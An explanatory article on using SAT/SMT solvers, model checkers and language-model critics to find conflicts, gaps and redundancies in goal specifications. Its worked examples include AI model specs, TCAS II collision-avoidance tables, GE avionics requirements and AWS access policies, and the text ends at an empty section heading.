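# Automated consistency and conflict checking of goal specifications

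## Goal specifications and the faults a machine can look for

A goal specification is a written set of rules, goals and priorities that describes how its authors want a system to behave. Examples include a bank's table of lending decisions, a list of requirements for a care robot, and the long prose documents that AI companies publish for their language models, such as the OpenAI Model Spec and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. These prose documents are called model specs. Developers use them to train models, steer them in operation and evaluate them, so a mistake in the text can end up in the product's behaviour.

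Many such mistakes appear only when rules are combined. Suppose a developer tells a chatbot that a summary must have at most 100 words and that an answer about medication must have at least 120. Both rules are sensible, because people who ask for a summary want something short and an answer about medication needs room for dosage and warnings. But if a user asks for a summary of a painkiller leaflet, no answer can obey both rules. Automated consistency checking uses software to find cases like this before a user does. Its purpose is auditability, a reviewer's ability to establish what a specification requires, permits and leaves open.

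### From decision tables to prose

The simplest format is the decision table. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that many businesses use, which follows a standard called Decision Model and Notation (DMN). Columns hold the inputs and outputs of a decision, and each row is a rule. A rule applies when all its input conditions hold, and together these conditions are its trigger. The length rules fit this format well. With one column for the kind of request and another for the topic, rule 1 has "summary" and "any", and rule 2 has "any" and "medication". A reader who compares the two rows has a fair chance of noticing that one request can match both.

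Tables, though, have no natural place for deadlines or exceptions, and people who write rules want both. Restricted languages, which look like English but allow only a fixed set of sentence patterns, can express them. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses one that lawyers, ethicists and engineers can all write in. One of its rules, for a robot that helps patients dress, requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the patient is underdressed. A reviewer also has to think about time, because whether this rule conflicts with another may depend on what happened ten minutes before the request.

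Engineers of aircraft and other critical systems often go further and write requirements in temporal logic, a notation with symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until". Every formula then has exactly one meaning, but human readers may not be able to work it out. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this by showing 62 people small temporal-logic specifications for a team in a game of capture the flag and asking whether every plan that met the specification would win. Participants could answer that it would, that no plan could meet the specification, or that some plans that met it would lose. They were right 45% of the time. They did worst when a specification allowed a losing plan, which is the case that matters most. There they were wrong more often than right, and they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Neither the length nor the nesting of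 a formula made a significant difference, though none of the formulas had more than 49 symbols. The results cast doubt on the common assumption that people can review a specification once it is written in logic.

Prose is at the far end of the range. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's document contains hard rules that no user can override, defaults that users can override, rubrics for weighing considerations in grey areas, and worked examples near difficult boundaries. In an earlier edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) says that broad goals alone cannot settle what to do when those goals conflict. Anthropic's document, which Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) count at 20,000 words, relies less on rules. Anthropic acknowledges that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate than clear rules, which are transparent and make violations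 easy to spot, but says that judgment can adapt to situations that rules fail to anticipate. Anthropic also warns that the document may be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory" in places.

Each step along the range lets authors express more of what they mean, including exceptions and the difference between *may*, *should* and *must*, but also gives the reviewer more to keep in mind when comparing rules.

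### The arithmetic of interaction

A reviewer can read a specification of 400 rules in perhaps a day, but comparing every pair of rules would take about 33 forty-hour weeks at one minute per pair. This is because *n* rules form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which for 400 rules makes 79,800. Real specifications can be this large. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) splits the OpenAI Model Spec into 405 rules, which gives over 80,000 pairs.

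Checking pairs is not enough either, because three rules can conflict even when no two of them do. For example, one rule might limit summaries to 100 words, another might require a standard 60-word warning in every answer about medication, and a third might require a separate 60-word note in every answer to a minor. Any two of these rules can be followed together. All three apply only when a minor asks for a summary of a medication leaflet, and they then conflict because the warning and note alone take 120 words. A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. For 400 rules that is 10,586,800, and checking them at one minute each would take one person about 88 working years.

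Reviewers skip pairs of rules that look unrelated, and they are nearly always right to, since almost all pairs govern different behaviour, as Xie and colleagues point out. But two rules can interact without looking related. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, describes a test in which two language models received a store of coding rules and a new rule about preserving data types. The experimenters asked which stored rules the new one contradicted. The correct answer was a rule about invalid input, which shared no vocabulary with the new rule, and each model missed it in all five attempts. The paper claims no miss rate from this single conflict. On eleven pairs that the experimenters had written to oppose each other, one model found nine and the other five.

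OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can hold the full set of behaviours, the training process and the consequences in their head, and relies on many contributors and reviewers to compensate. More reviewers certainly help improve individual rules, but it is less clear that they help with interactions between rules, unless someone has the job of comparing the parts that different people read.

### Conflicts, gaps and redundant rules

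Software can only look for a fault that somebody has defined. The central one is the conflict: a possible situation in which several rules apply and no behaviour satisfies them all. For two rules with triggers *P*₁ and *P*₂ and required behaviours *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, one can write it as

$$\exists s.\; P_1(s) \land P_2(s) \land \neg\exists b.\,\big(Q_1(s,b) \land Q_2(s,b)\big)$$

Two rules conflict if both triggers hold in some situation *s* and no behaviour *b* meets both requirements in *s*. Xie and colleagues use a definition of this form for model specs and add two conditions. The rules must have the same level of authority, because a document that ranks its rules already settles conflicts between ranks, and the surrounding text must not resolve the conflict. A concrete situation that shows the fault is called a witness. The request to summarize the painkiller leaflet is a witness for the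 length rules.

Two rules can apply to the same request without conflicting. If rule 2 asked for at least 60 words, the leaflet request would still trigger both rules, and an answer of 80 words would satisfy both. Decision tables make this distinction explicit because whoever writes the table declares what should happen when several rows match. Calvanese and colleagues describe the main options: at most one row may match, several may match if they agree on the output, or the matching row with the highest priority determines the output. An overlap that is an error under the first option is harmless under the third.

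A gap is a possible situation that no rule covers. For example, neither of the length rules covers a request for a poem, though the developer may well have intended that. Someone writing a decision table can declare it complete, meaning that every possible input must match at least one row, or incomplete, meaning that unmatched inputs are acceptable. Prose specifications seldom include such a declaration, so a tool can list the gaps, but a person has to decide which are deliberate.

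A rule is redundant if removing it does not change what the set permits. Suppose the developer adds a third rule, that a summary of a news article has at most 150 words. Rule 1 already caps every summary at 100 words, so the new rule has no effect. It does no direct harm, but it is probably a mistake, because whoever wrote it seems to have wanted to allow longer summaries for news. Barnat, Bauch and colleagues (2015), in *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems*, give a mechanical test for redundancy. A rule is redundant exactly when the other rules imply it, so the test adds the rule's negation to the others and checks whether the result is contradictory.

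All of these definitions refer to possible situations, and software cannot determine which situations are possible until someone supplies the facts. A background assumption is a fact stated to rule out situations that cannot occur. Barnat and colleagues give the example of a plane that is either in the air or on the ground, but never both. Without this assumption, a tool may report conflicts that arise only if the plane is in the air and on the ground at the same time.

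### What the tools take in and give back

Most of this checking uses four kinds of tool. A SAT solver takes a formula of true-or-false variables and either returns values that make it true, in which case the formula is satisfiable, or reports that no such values exist, in which case it is unsatisfiable. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers, strings and other data, so it can handle "at most 100 words" directly. A model checker takes a formal model of a system and a property over time, such as "every request eventually gets a response", and either confirms that the property holds or returns a run of the system that violates it. A language-model critic takes the rules as prose and returns a judgment in prose, without a proof.

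The first three methods require translating the rules into logic, and the check misses anything the translation leaves out. The language-model critic avoids that step, but its users have to set standards for its reports. Xie and colleagues accept a report from their critic only if it contains a witness, an explanation of why both rules apply, and an argument that the context does not resolve the conflict.

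Calvanese and colleagues object that general-purpose solvers determine only whether a whole set of rules is satisfiable, not which rows overlap or are missing. The objection is fair when a user submits the rules and asks only that one question. Its force therefore depends on which questions the user asks, as the two length rules show.

### The length rules in a solver

Let *s* stand for "the request is for a summary", *m* for "the request is about medication", and *w* for the number of words in the answer. The rules become

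$$\text{Rule 1: } s \Rightarrow w \le 100 \qquad\qquad \text{Rule 2: } m \Rightarrow w \ge 120$$

The arrow means "if … then", and in logic an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The table shows what an SMT solver returns as the input changes.

| Input to the solver | Answer | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules 1 and 2 | Satisfiable | A request for a poem; any length will do |
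| Rules 1 and 2, and *s* | Satisfiable | A summary of a novel in 80 words |
| Rules 1 and 2, and *m* | Satisfiable | A full answer about a drug in 150 words |
| Rules 1 and 2, and both *s* and *m* | Unsatisfiable | *w* cannot be at most 100 and at least 120 |
| *s* and *m*, with the assumption that they never coincide | Unsatisfiable | The situation itself cannot occur |

The first line checks whether all the rules can hold together. The result, yes, is correct but useless, because a request for a poem triggers neither rule and so satisfies both. The conflict appears only in the fourth line, after the solver's user asserts both triggers.

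The last line needs some care, because a solver can return "unsatisfiable" even when the rules do not conflict. Suppose the chatbot belongs to a pharmacy whose software sends every question about medication to a separate form, where nobody can ask for a summary. The developer can then add the background assumption that *s* and *m* are never true together, which removes the conflict. But a solver given the rules, both triggers and the assumption together would still return "unsatisfiable", because the assumption contradicts the triggers. To avoid reporting a false conflict, the check must first test whether the triggers can coincide under the assumptions and, only if they can, add the rules and test again.

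The assumption is also a claim about the world, which the solver does not verify. If the form does accept requests for summaries, the conflict remains, but the check no longer finds it.

A result of "unsatisfiable" is not enough when the input has 400 rules instead of two, because the reviewer needs to know which rules conflict. An unsatisfiable core is a contradictory subset of the rules, and it is minimal if removing any one of its rules removes the contradiction. With both triggers asserted, rules 1 and 2 form a minimal core, and the reviewer can ignore the other 398. Vuotto (2018), in *Consistency Checking of Functional Requirements*, describes a simple way to find a minimal core. The method removes one rule and checks the rest. If the rest is still contradictory, the contradiction didn't need that rule, so the method discards it. If the rest is now consistent, the method puts the rule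 back. It repeats this for each rule in turn, which takes one check per rule, and Vuotto calls it quite inefficient.

A specification may contain more than one core. In Barnat and colleagues' example of a cabin heater, one requirement is that requests for more heat keep coming and the heater always eventually grants them. This contradicts a second requirement, that the fuel is finite, and separately contradicts a third, that an override command stops all further requests. A tool that stopped at the first core would miss the second conflict, so their method looks for all the minimal cores.

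### Why "can all the rules hold together?" is too weak

The problem with the poem example arises with almost any set of conditional rules. A satisfiability check looks for one possible situation in which every rule is satisfied, and a situation that triggers none of the rules satisfies them all. If such a situation exists, a specification with 400 conditional rules and fifty serious conflicts would pass. The check does catch rules that conflict in every situation, such as "answer only in English" and "answer only in French". If the second rule is changed to "answer only in the user's language", the pair passes because the user may write in English, even though no answer can obey both rules when the user writes in French. A reviewer wants to know whether any situation produces a conflict like this, which a satisfiability check doesn't test.

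Barnat and colleagues give an example of two requirements on a signal. The first requires that once the signal is active, it stays active in the next time step, and the second requires that it is then inactive in the next time step. These are logically consistent because the signal may never become active, though hardly any reader would call them consistent. The method reveals the contradiction by adding the requirement that the signal becomes active at some point.

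Verification specialists have long known this problem as vacuity. Vuotto illustrates it with the requirement that every message is eventually received, which holds in any system that sends no messages. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls this form antecedent failure, because the "if" part never comes true and the requirement therefore holds whatever the "then" part is. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), in 2001 researchers described an efficient way to detect vacuity, and commercial model checkers now check for it as a standard step after a property passes.

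The obvious repair is to assert triggers, but asserting them one at a time misses some conflicts. Feng and colleagues use this single-trigger test to find rules that can never apply without some rule being broken. Suppose one rule has the robot open the curtains within 30 minutes when a dressed patient asks, and another forbids opening them for 40 minutes after any request. Whenever the first rule applies, one of the two must be broken. The length rules would pass the single-trigger test, as the second and third lines of the table show, because each can apply on its own without conflict. To catch their conflict, a check has to assert both triggers together or search directly for a situation from which no permitted behaviour remains. Feng and colleagues define a second, more demanding kind of conflict for this purpose.

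Automated checking is not worth using on two rules about word counts, since anyone who reads both will see the problem. It might be worth using to compare rules 17 and 311 in a set of 400, written by different people in different years and sharing no vocabulary. This has to be tested on real rules, and counting the reported faults is not enough, because some reports are false and others concern situations nobody cares about. Each test should be judged by what it lets a reviewer establish that reading alone would not have shown.

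## Overlaps and gaps in aircraft collision-avoidance tables

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, monitors the airspace around an aircraft and tells the crew to take evasive action when a collision is imminent. In the United States, every commercial aircraft that carries 30 or more passengers must have it. Its requirements document is a little over 400 pages long and uses a notation designed for review by aviation experts who are not computer scientists. In 1996, Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson published a method for automatically finding conflicts and gaps in such documents, which they tested on the TCAS II requirements.

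TCAS II classifies each nearby aircraft as a threat, a potential threat, proximate traffic or other traffic, and tables give the conditions for moving an aircraft from one class to another. In *Automated Integrative Analysis of State-Based Requirements*, Czerny and Heimdahl reproduce the table for downgrading an aircraft from proximate traffic to other traffic. It has ten rows, one for each condition, and eight columns. Each column is a combination of true and false entries, and the aircraft is downgraded if any column matches. Several of the conditions refer to other tables, some of which refer to further tables. To find out whether an aircraft could qualify for a downgrade and an upgrade to threat at the same time, a reviewer has to work through them all.

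### Two tests and a small example

Heimdahl and Leveson's method applies two tests. In the terms of a decision table, no two rows with different outputs may apply to the same input, and the conditions of all the rows taken together must cover every input. If row *i* has condition *P*ᵢ and output *o*ᵢ, the table fails when either of these formulas is satisfiable:

$$\text{Overlap: } P_i(x) \land P_j(x), \text{ where } o_i \neq o_j \qquad\qquad \text{Gap: } \neg P_1(x) \land \neg P_2(x) \land \dots \land \neg P_n(x)$$

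A follow-up paper on the prototype tool, *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, describes the work as determining whether large Boolean expressions are tautologies, formulas that are true in every case. This is equivalent to checking satisfiability, since a formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.

Here is an invented table for a much simpler collision-avoidance system, where *d* is the distance to the other aircraft in miles.

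| Row | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | *d* < 3 | Tell the crew to climb |
| Warn | 3 < *d* ≤ 6 | Sound a warning |
| Nothing | *d* > 5 | Do nothing |

The three-row table contains two mistakes that are easy to make. At distances above 5 miles and up to 6, it requires the system both to issue a warning and to do nothing. At exactly 3 miles, no row applies because the inequalities on both sides are strict.

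Comparing pairs of rows is enough to find every conflict in a table like this, because each row specifies exactly one output. If several rows apply and no output satisfies them all, at least two of them must specify different outputs, and the overlap test finds that pair. Three length rules for a chatbot can conflict even when no two of them do, because each rule allows more than one answer.

Gaps in a table can be defined precisely because the author has declared the inputs. The example has one input, distance, which can be any value from zero up, so any distance that no row covers is a gap. Such a gap is clearly a mistake, since the system needs an output at every distance. In a model spec, by contrast, nobody has listed every feature that a request to a chatbot might have, and some gaps are deliberate. Even for a table, though, the test covers only the inputs that the author thought of.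 A table based on distance alone can be complete and still be dangerous if the speed of approach matters.

### How a solver searches

A SAT solver can find the overlap, but it works only with true-or-false variables, so someone has to translate the table first. Let *a* stand for *d* < 3, *b* for *d* > 3, *c* for *d* ≤ 6 and *e* for *d* > 5. Let *C*, *W* and *N* mean that the climb, warn and nothing rows apply. Then *C* requires *a*, *W* requires both *b* and *c*, and *N* requires *e*. To search for all overlaps at once, the user adds a formula which is true when at least two rows apply:

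$$(C \lor W) \land (C \lor N) \land (W \lor N)$$

The solver has no information that *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* all refer to the same distance, so the user also specifies that *a* and *b* are never both true and that *a* and *e* are never both true. The search then goes like this.

| Step | What happens in the example |
|---|---|
| Assign | Nothing forces a value yet, so the solver guesses that *C* is true. |
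| Propagate | *C* forces *a* to be true, which forces *b* and *e* to be false. Without *b*, *W* must be false. Without *e*, *N* must be false. |
| Meet a contradiction | The formula requires *W* or *N*, and both are false. |
| Learn | The contradiction followed from the guess *C*, so the solver adds "not *C*" to the formula. |
| Backtrack | The solver undoes the guess and sets *C* to false. This forces *W* and *N* to be true, and with them *b*, *c* and *e*. Setting *a* to false satisfies everything that remains. |

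The solver returns "satisfiable" and the values it found (over 3, at most 6 and over 5). The search also showed that the climb row overlaps with no other row. If the solver had reached a contradiction with no guesses left to undo, it would have returned "unsatisfiable", and the table would have had no overlap.

This example needed only one guess. On a large formula, a solver may be dozens of guesses deep when it reaches a contradiction, and often only two or three of them caused it. The solver then learns a clause that rules out that small combination and goes back past the irrelevant guesses. This is why solvers can often handle formulas with many thousands of variables, although the number of possible assignments doubles with each added variable. Success isn't guaranteed, and there are some quite small formulas that no known solver can handle.

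An SMT solver adds a component that does arithmetic, so the user can write *d* < 3 directly and doesn't have to supply facts about numbers. In a gap, no row applies, so *a* and *e* must be false, and *b* and *c* cannot both be true. Suppose the Boolean part first sets *b* to true, which makes *c* false. The arithmetic part then needs a *d* that is at least 3, over 3, over 6 and at most 5, but no number is both over 6 and at most 5. The solver adds a clause saying that *c* or *e* must be true, and backtracks. Since *e* is false, *c* must now be true, and so *b* must be false. Now *d* must be at least 3 and at most 3, so the arithmetic part returns *d* = 3 as the witness for the gap, which the table's author can check by hand.

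### Four million reports and no fault

Heimdahl and Leveson found a real conflict in TCAS II. The system has a sensitivity level that governs how early it raises an alert, and in an early version of the requirements the same conditions allowed a move from level 4 to either level 2 or level 5. Other researchers later applied a quite different method, model checking, to the specification, and their slide *Deterministic transitions* records that their check for nondeterminism found the same case.

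False reports were the harder problem. The symbolic tools of the 1990s mostly stored conditions as binary decision diagrams, graphs that represent a Boolean formula in a standard form. These tools are fast and fully automatic, but they treat a comparison such as *d* > 6 as a letter with no numeric meaning, as the SAT solver did above. Unless someone supplies the facts that connect the letters, the tools report combinations that cannot occur.

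Czerny and Heimdahl sort the causes of such spurious reports into four classes. The first is a pair of conditions that plainly contradict each other. The second is a chain of linear comparisons that can't all hold, such as *i* > *j*, *j* > *k* and *i* − *k* < 0. The third is nonlinear expressions. The fourth is facts about the structure of the state machine or about the environment that the formal model leaves out. A modern SMT solver can automatically handle the first two classes and some of the third, but no solver can handle the fourth, because the model doesn't contain the necessary facts.

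In their largest example, they compared the condition for downgrading an aircraft from proximate traffic to other traffic with the condition for upgrading it to a threat. The symbolic tool reported over four million potential inconsistencies. The model contained an input for whether the other aircraft reports its altitude and a small state machine that tracks altitude reporting. Whenever the input is true, the state machine must be in its "yes" state, but the tool lacked this fact. After the researchers added it and switched on some simple procedures for reasoning about comparisons, the tool reported no inconsistencies. They also tried PVS, a theorem prover that can reason about arithmetic. They stopped it after it had run for over a day without the extra fact. When they included the fact, PVS proved the two conditions consistent in 45 seconds.

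They then checked fourteen more pairs of conditions. Five pairs passed within seconds. For the other nine, the symbolic tool reported between 4 and 403 inconsistencies, which PVS cut to between 1 and 46. The researchers inspected the remaining reports, thought they were probably real, and sent them to the specification's maintainers. The maintainers replied that in their version of the notation, a transition out of a higher-level state overrides one out of a lower-level state. The two could therefore never conflict, and none of the fifteen pairs contained a fault.

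The check was still useful because it showed that some of the most complex conditions in the document are consistent. But the analysts reached that result by learning how the maintainers read the notation. In a business decision table, the author would have declared a priority between overlapping rows, and the tool could have used it from the start. As a working rule, Czerny and Heimdahl assumed that a very long list of reports was mostly spurious, since the specification's authors had meant to write a consistent document, and looked for the missing fact before reading the reports. This is sensible as long as somebody checks that the fact is true.

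### Requirements at General Electric

In 2010, General Electric began a research program on this kind of checking for its avionics. The program led to a tool named ASSERT, which Moitra, Siu and colleagues describe in *Towards Development of Complete and Conflict-Free Requirements*. Engineers write requirements in restricted English, and each requirement sets one variable under a stated condition. ASSERT groups the requirements by the variable they set and checks each group separately, so it never has to compare a requirement about pressure with one about the landing gear. A theorem prover does the checking, and SMT solvers generate test cases.

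Their example is a pressure sensor with two channels. The engineers want a fault flag to be true only when the two readings differ by more than 15 and the sensor's status is good. A first draft has these requirements:

- Set the flag to true when the difference is at least 15 and the status is good.
- Set the flag to false when the difference is at most 15.

ASSERT reports a conflict and shows a case where the difference is exactly 15. The engineer changes "at least 15" to "more than 15", and the tool then reports a gap, with a case where the difference is over 15 and the status is bad. Adding a third requirement that covers a bad status closes the gap. The gap was also in the first draft, where an engineer looking only for the boundary error could easily have missed it.

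Moitra and colleagues at GE describe an avionics project that ended with 1,002 requirements and no reported errors. A complete analysis took under half an hour, which is good evidence that the method is fast enough for daily use. The figures are weaker evidence of how much the method helps, because the researchers do not report how many faults the tool found along the way, or how many of those faults reviewers would have caught anyway.

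They also state that ASSERT's error reports never include false alarms, because the tool reports an error only when it has a proof. It lists cases that it can neither prove nor refute separately, as potential errors. The claim holds for the requirements as written. Engineers can also record background assumptions in ASSERT, but they have to think of them first.

### Tables with memory

The sensor requirements and the distance table depend only on current values, but many real requirements also depend on the past. Simulink, a widely used program for modelling control systems, has a Requirements Table feature in which each row has an "if" part and a "then" part. As of 2022, its built-in check for conflicts and gaps handled only tables whose requirements don't depend on the past. In 2024, *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements*, by Menghi, Balai and colleagues, proposed a check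 for tables whose requirements do. Four of the five authors work at MathWorks, the company that makes Simulink. The paper illustrates the problem with a vehicle.

| Row | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | throttle > 0 | speed = previous speed + throttle |
| Limit | previous speed = 160 | speed < 160 |
| Slow down | throttle < 0 | speed < previous speed |

If the vehicle is at 160 and the driver presses the throttle, the accelerate and limit rows cannot both hold. If the vehicle is at 160 and the throttle is negative, the limit and slow-down rows both apply, but any speed below 160 satisfies both. The older overlap test would report both cases. Menghi and colleagues therefore use a more exact definition, under which a table is consistent if, for every sequence of inputs, some sequence of outputs satisfies all the rows at every step. They define a gap separately for each output, as a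 moment when no row that mentions the output applies. The vehicle table has a gap when the throttle is zero and the previous speed is not 160.

Menghi and colleagues prove that no program can decide every case under the exact definition. Their proof builds on a known result that no program can determine, for every polynomial equation *A* = 0 with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. A table whose only row is "if *A* ≠ 0, then *y* = 0" has a gap exactly when the equation has a solution, so a program that could detect gaps in every table could also determine whether any such equation has a solution. The proof needs polynomials that few engineers would write, and checking for gaps is decidable for tables with no memory and only linear comparisons, like the distance table.

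To see how often the problem matters in practice, they built a tool that translates tables into formulas for Z3, an SMT solver. The translation has an unbounded version, which covers sequences of any length, and a bounded version, which covers a fixed number of steps. No public collection of suitable tables existed, so they wrote four templates with three rows and a threshold each, one for each combination of complete or incomplete and consistent or inconsistent. In one template, a counter goes up whenever the input is positive but has to drop once it reaches the threshold, so the conflict appears only after that many steps. Setting the threshold to 40 values between 50 and 2,000 gave 160 tables. Each run had a two-hour limit.

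| What the solver had to establish | Unbounded | Bounded |
|---|---|---|
| A complete table has no gap | Confirmed in nearly all runs | Confirmed in nearly all runs |
| An incomplete table has a gap | No answer | Found in over 98% of runs |
| An inconsistent table has a conflict | No answer | Found in over 98% of runs |
| A consistent table has no conflict | No answer | No answer |

When it succeeded, the bounded version determined whether tables were complete in under 20 seconds and found conflicts in under three minutes. Lowering the threshold to between 10 and 50 let it confirm that some tables were consistent, but one run took 100 minutes even at a threshold of 10.

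The bounded results also benefited from the researchers knowing at which step each conflict would appear, which an engineer would not normally know. They set the number of steps just high enough to reach the conflict, and with a lower number the solver can miss it. Menghi and colleagues suggest raising the number gradually and taking each run without a conflict as further reason for confidence, which is reasonable but does not prove that no conflict exists. Their tables differ only in the threshold, so the experiment measures how well the method handles long sequences, not how well it handles tables with hundreds of rows.

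The last line of the results looks worse than it needs to. In both consistent templates, the conditions of the three rows exclude one another: the system is starting up, the input has risen by exactly one, or it has not. The 1996 overlap test would establish this almost instantly. Each row can also be satisfied on its own, whatever happened before, so the tables must be consistent and there is no need to search through sequences. Czerny and Heimdahl recommended trying the simple methods first and keeping the computationally demanding ones for what remains. That order suits these tables too, with the exact definition applied only to pairs of rows that overlap.

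## Access policies checked by SMT solvers at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, uses SMT solvers to check customers' access policies automatically, millions of times a day by Amazon's count. These policies determine who may do what with the files, message queues and other resources that a customer keeps in the cloud. A single mistake in a policy can let anyone on the internet read private files.

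An AWS policy is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies some actions on some resources for some people or programs, and it may add conditions, such as a range of network addresses. AWS refuses a request unless at least one statement allows it, and a matching deny statement overrides every allow statement. Policies can use wildcards. For example, `cs240/*` covers every file in the folder cs240. Some customers used to search their policies for risky patterns, such as a wildcard where a user's name should be. This search doesn't account for how the statements combine, so it can miss a leak.

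Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, a tool that does take the combination into account. It translates a policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests that the policy grants. If the allow statements are *A*₁ to *A*ₘ and the deny statements are *D*₁ to *D*ₙ, the formula for a request *x* is

$$\text{Granted}(x) = \big(A_1(x) \lor \dots \lor A_m(x)\big) \land \neg\big(D_1(x) \lor \dots \lor D_n(x)\big)$$

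### Comparing an old policy with a new one

Once two policies are formulas, a solver can compare them. Backes and colleagues give two short policies for a university course, and it is easy to imagine a department replacing one with the other. Under the old policy, students can read Exam.pdf, and teaching assistants can read both Exam.pdf and Answer.pdf. Under the new policy, everybody can read everything in the course folder, except that students cannot read Answer.pdf. If *p* is the person asking and *r* is the file, the formulas are

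$$\text{Old: } (p = \text{student} \land r = \text{Exam}) \lor \big(p = \text{assistant} \land (r = \text{Exam} \lor r = \text{Answer})\big)$$

$$\text{New: } r \text{ is in the folder} \land \neg(p = \text{student} \land r = \text{Answer})$$

The new policy looks careful because it explicitly prohibits the one thing that students must not do. To find out what it changes, the department asks the solver whether any request satisfies this formula:

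$$\text{New}(p, r) \land \neg\text{Old}(p, r)$$

The formula is satisfiable, for example by a visitor's request for Exam.pdf. The old policy covers only students and assistants, so it refuses the request. The new policy grants it because the file is in the folder and the visitor is not a student, which means the change has made the folder public.

The department can then swap the two policies and check whether anyone has lost access. This time the formula is unsatisfiable, because every request the old policy grants is for a file in the folder and none is from a student asking for the answers. Together, the two queries have four possible outcomes.

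| Does the new policy allow anything the old one refused? | Does it refuse anything the old one allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The policies are equivalent |
| Yes | No | The new policy is more permissive |
| No | Yes | The new policy is less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Neither contains the other |

The version of Zelkova that Backes and colleagues describe returned only the result, and they list returning a witness as future work. The witness matters because the department may have wanted a more permissive policy but almost certainly didn't want a visitor to read the exam.

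The same comparison can test a policy against a requirement. If the university wants its files to be readable only from its own network, it can write that limit as a policy and check whether the department's policy allows any access outside it. Someone still has to write the limit, but the administrator doesn't have to learn a second notation.

### Why the check became routine

AWS found that it could check every customer's policies for public access without any such work. Amazon's file storage service uses Zelkova to label each storage folder "Public" or "Not Public". According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), AWS identifies the accounts, networks and users that a policy names as trusted and treats any access beyond a limited set of them as public. Because customers supply nothing, they can turn on the protection with a single click.

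Some policies that grant public access are hard to recognise by reading. Backes and colleagues give an example for a message queue that appears to accept messages from only one source. Its condition uses an operator meaning "all values of the source must equal this one". The condition is also true when a request names no source, so anyone can send messages to the queue. This is the vacuity problem in a live access rule, and Zelkova correctly marks the queue as open to the world.

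The figures on use and speed all come from Amazon. Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova runs between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. In a random sample of one million questions, it answered 99% in less than 160 milliseconds each. The figures are good evidence that solvers can check access policies at this scale, but they don't show how many leaks the checks prevented, because even a scheduled scan of an unchanged policy counts as a run.

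Speed also varies more than the 99% figure suggests. Wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast on every policy. Backes and colleagues found that a small change in how they wrote a formula could turn a problem that a solver finished quickly into one it never finished. For example, they asked whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. The answer is no, because any text that fits the longer pattern also fits the shorter one, but two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, failed to find that answer. Amazon therefore runs several solvers in parallel, including one it built for such patterns, and uses the first answer. If none arrives in time, Zelkova returns "unknown". Outside Amazon, *CloudSec* (2023), a paper on a similar open-source tool, also reports sudden drops in solver performance.

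### A language built for analysis

Zelkova had to work with an existing policy language, but AWS chose the features of Cedar, a newer language that developers can use in their own applications, partly so that solvers could analyse its policies. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) extends a peer-reviewed paper on the language's design. Cedar has permit and forbid policies, which it combines as AWS does. A request is refused by default, and a forbid policy overrides any permit policy. Policy authors can also supply a schema, which lists the kinds of users, resources and actions in the application and the data attached to each.

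For policies that fit their schema, the translation into logic is sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means that if the solver finds no difference between two policies, there is none. Completeness means that when it does find a difference, the example request it returns could occur under the schema. Decidability means that a program can always compute the answer, though not necessarily quickly.

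Cedar's designers had to prevent false reports. Suppose a rule applies only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Cedar does not allow circular membership, so the rule can never apply, but a solver without that fact would return two such teams as a witness. Stating the fact for all teams at once can make a solver run out of time. The designers noticed that a policy can refer to only a finite number of teams, and that stating the fact for those is enough. They built it in for every user, whereas analysts of the aircraft collision-avoidance system discovered their missing fact only after four million false reports. People who write policies must still supply facts about their particular business.

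Cutler and colleagues measured an average of 75 milliseconds to translate and solve a comparison on three example applications. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) reports times under 60 milliseconds for the analyses she tested, and possible mistakes in three of eight benchmarks. Both papers come from Amazon. The benchmarks are sample applications, so three in eight is not an estimate of how many working policies contain mistakes. Torlak is mainly concerned with the checker itself, because a small error in the translation could make its results wrong without any warning. She therefore gives machine-checked proofs for five analyses that an AWS service uses. The proofs exposed subtle bugs in the translation, but they assume that the solver's answer is correct.

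This analysis requires a less expressive language. Cutler and colleagues compare Cedar with Rego, in which policy authors can write recursive rules, search through data and decide how permissions and prohibitions combine. Rego is based on a language called Datalog, and no program can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent. Cedar has no general loops and no way to state a condition on every member of a collection, and it matches text only against simple wildcard patterns. A policy author can write a rule that applies if an order contains any product from a given list, but not one that applies if every product in the order costs less than $50. An emergency permission cannot take priority over a prohibition, so the author has to put the exception inside the prohibition, in an "unless" clause.

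Cedar also evaluates each request separately, so a limit of $500 per refund does not stop ten refunds of $400. The application can keep a running total and pass it to Cedar with each request. It could likewise check the prices itself and pass on the result as true or false. But the solver treats either value as an ordinary input, so it can't detect whether the application calculated it wrongly. Part of the specification is then in the application's code, which the solver doesn't check and a reviewer can't see in the policy.

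### Permissions that never take effect

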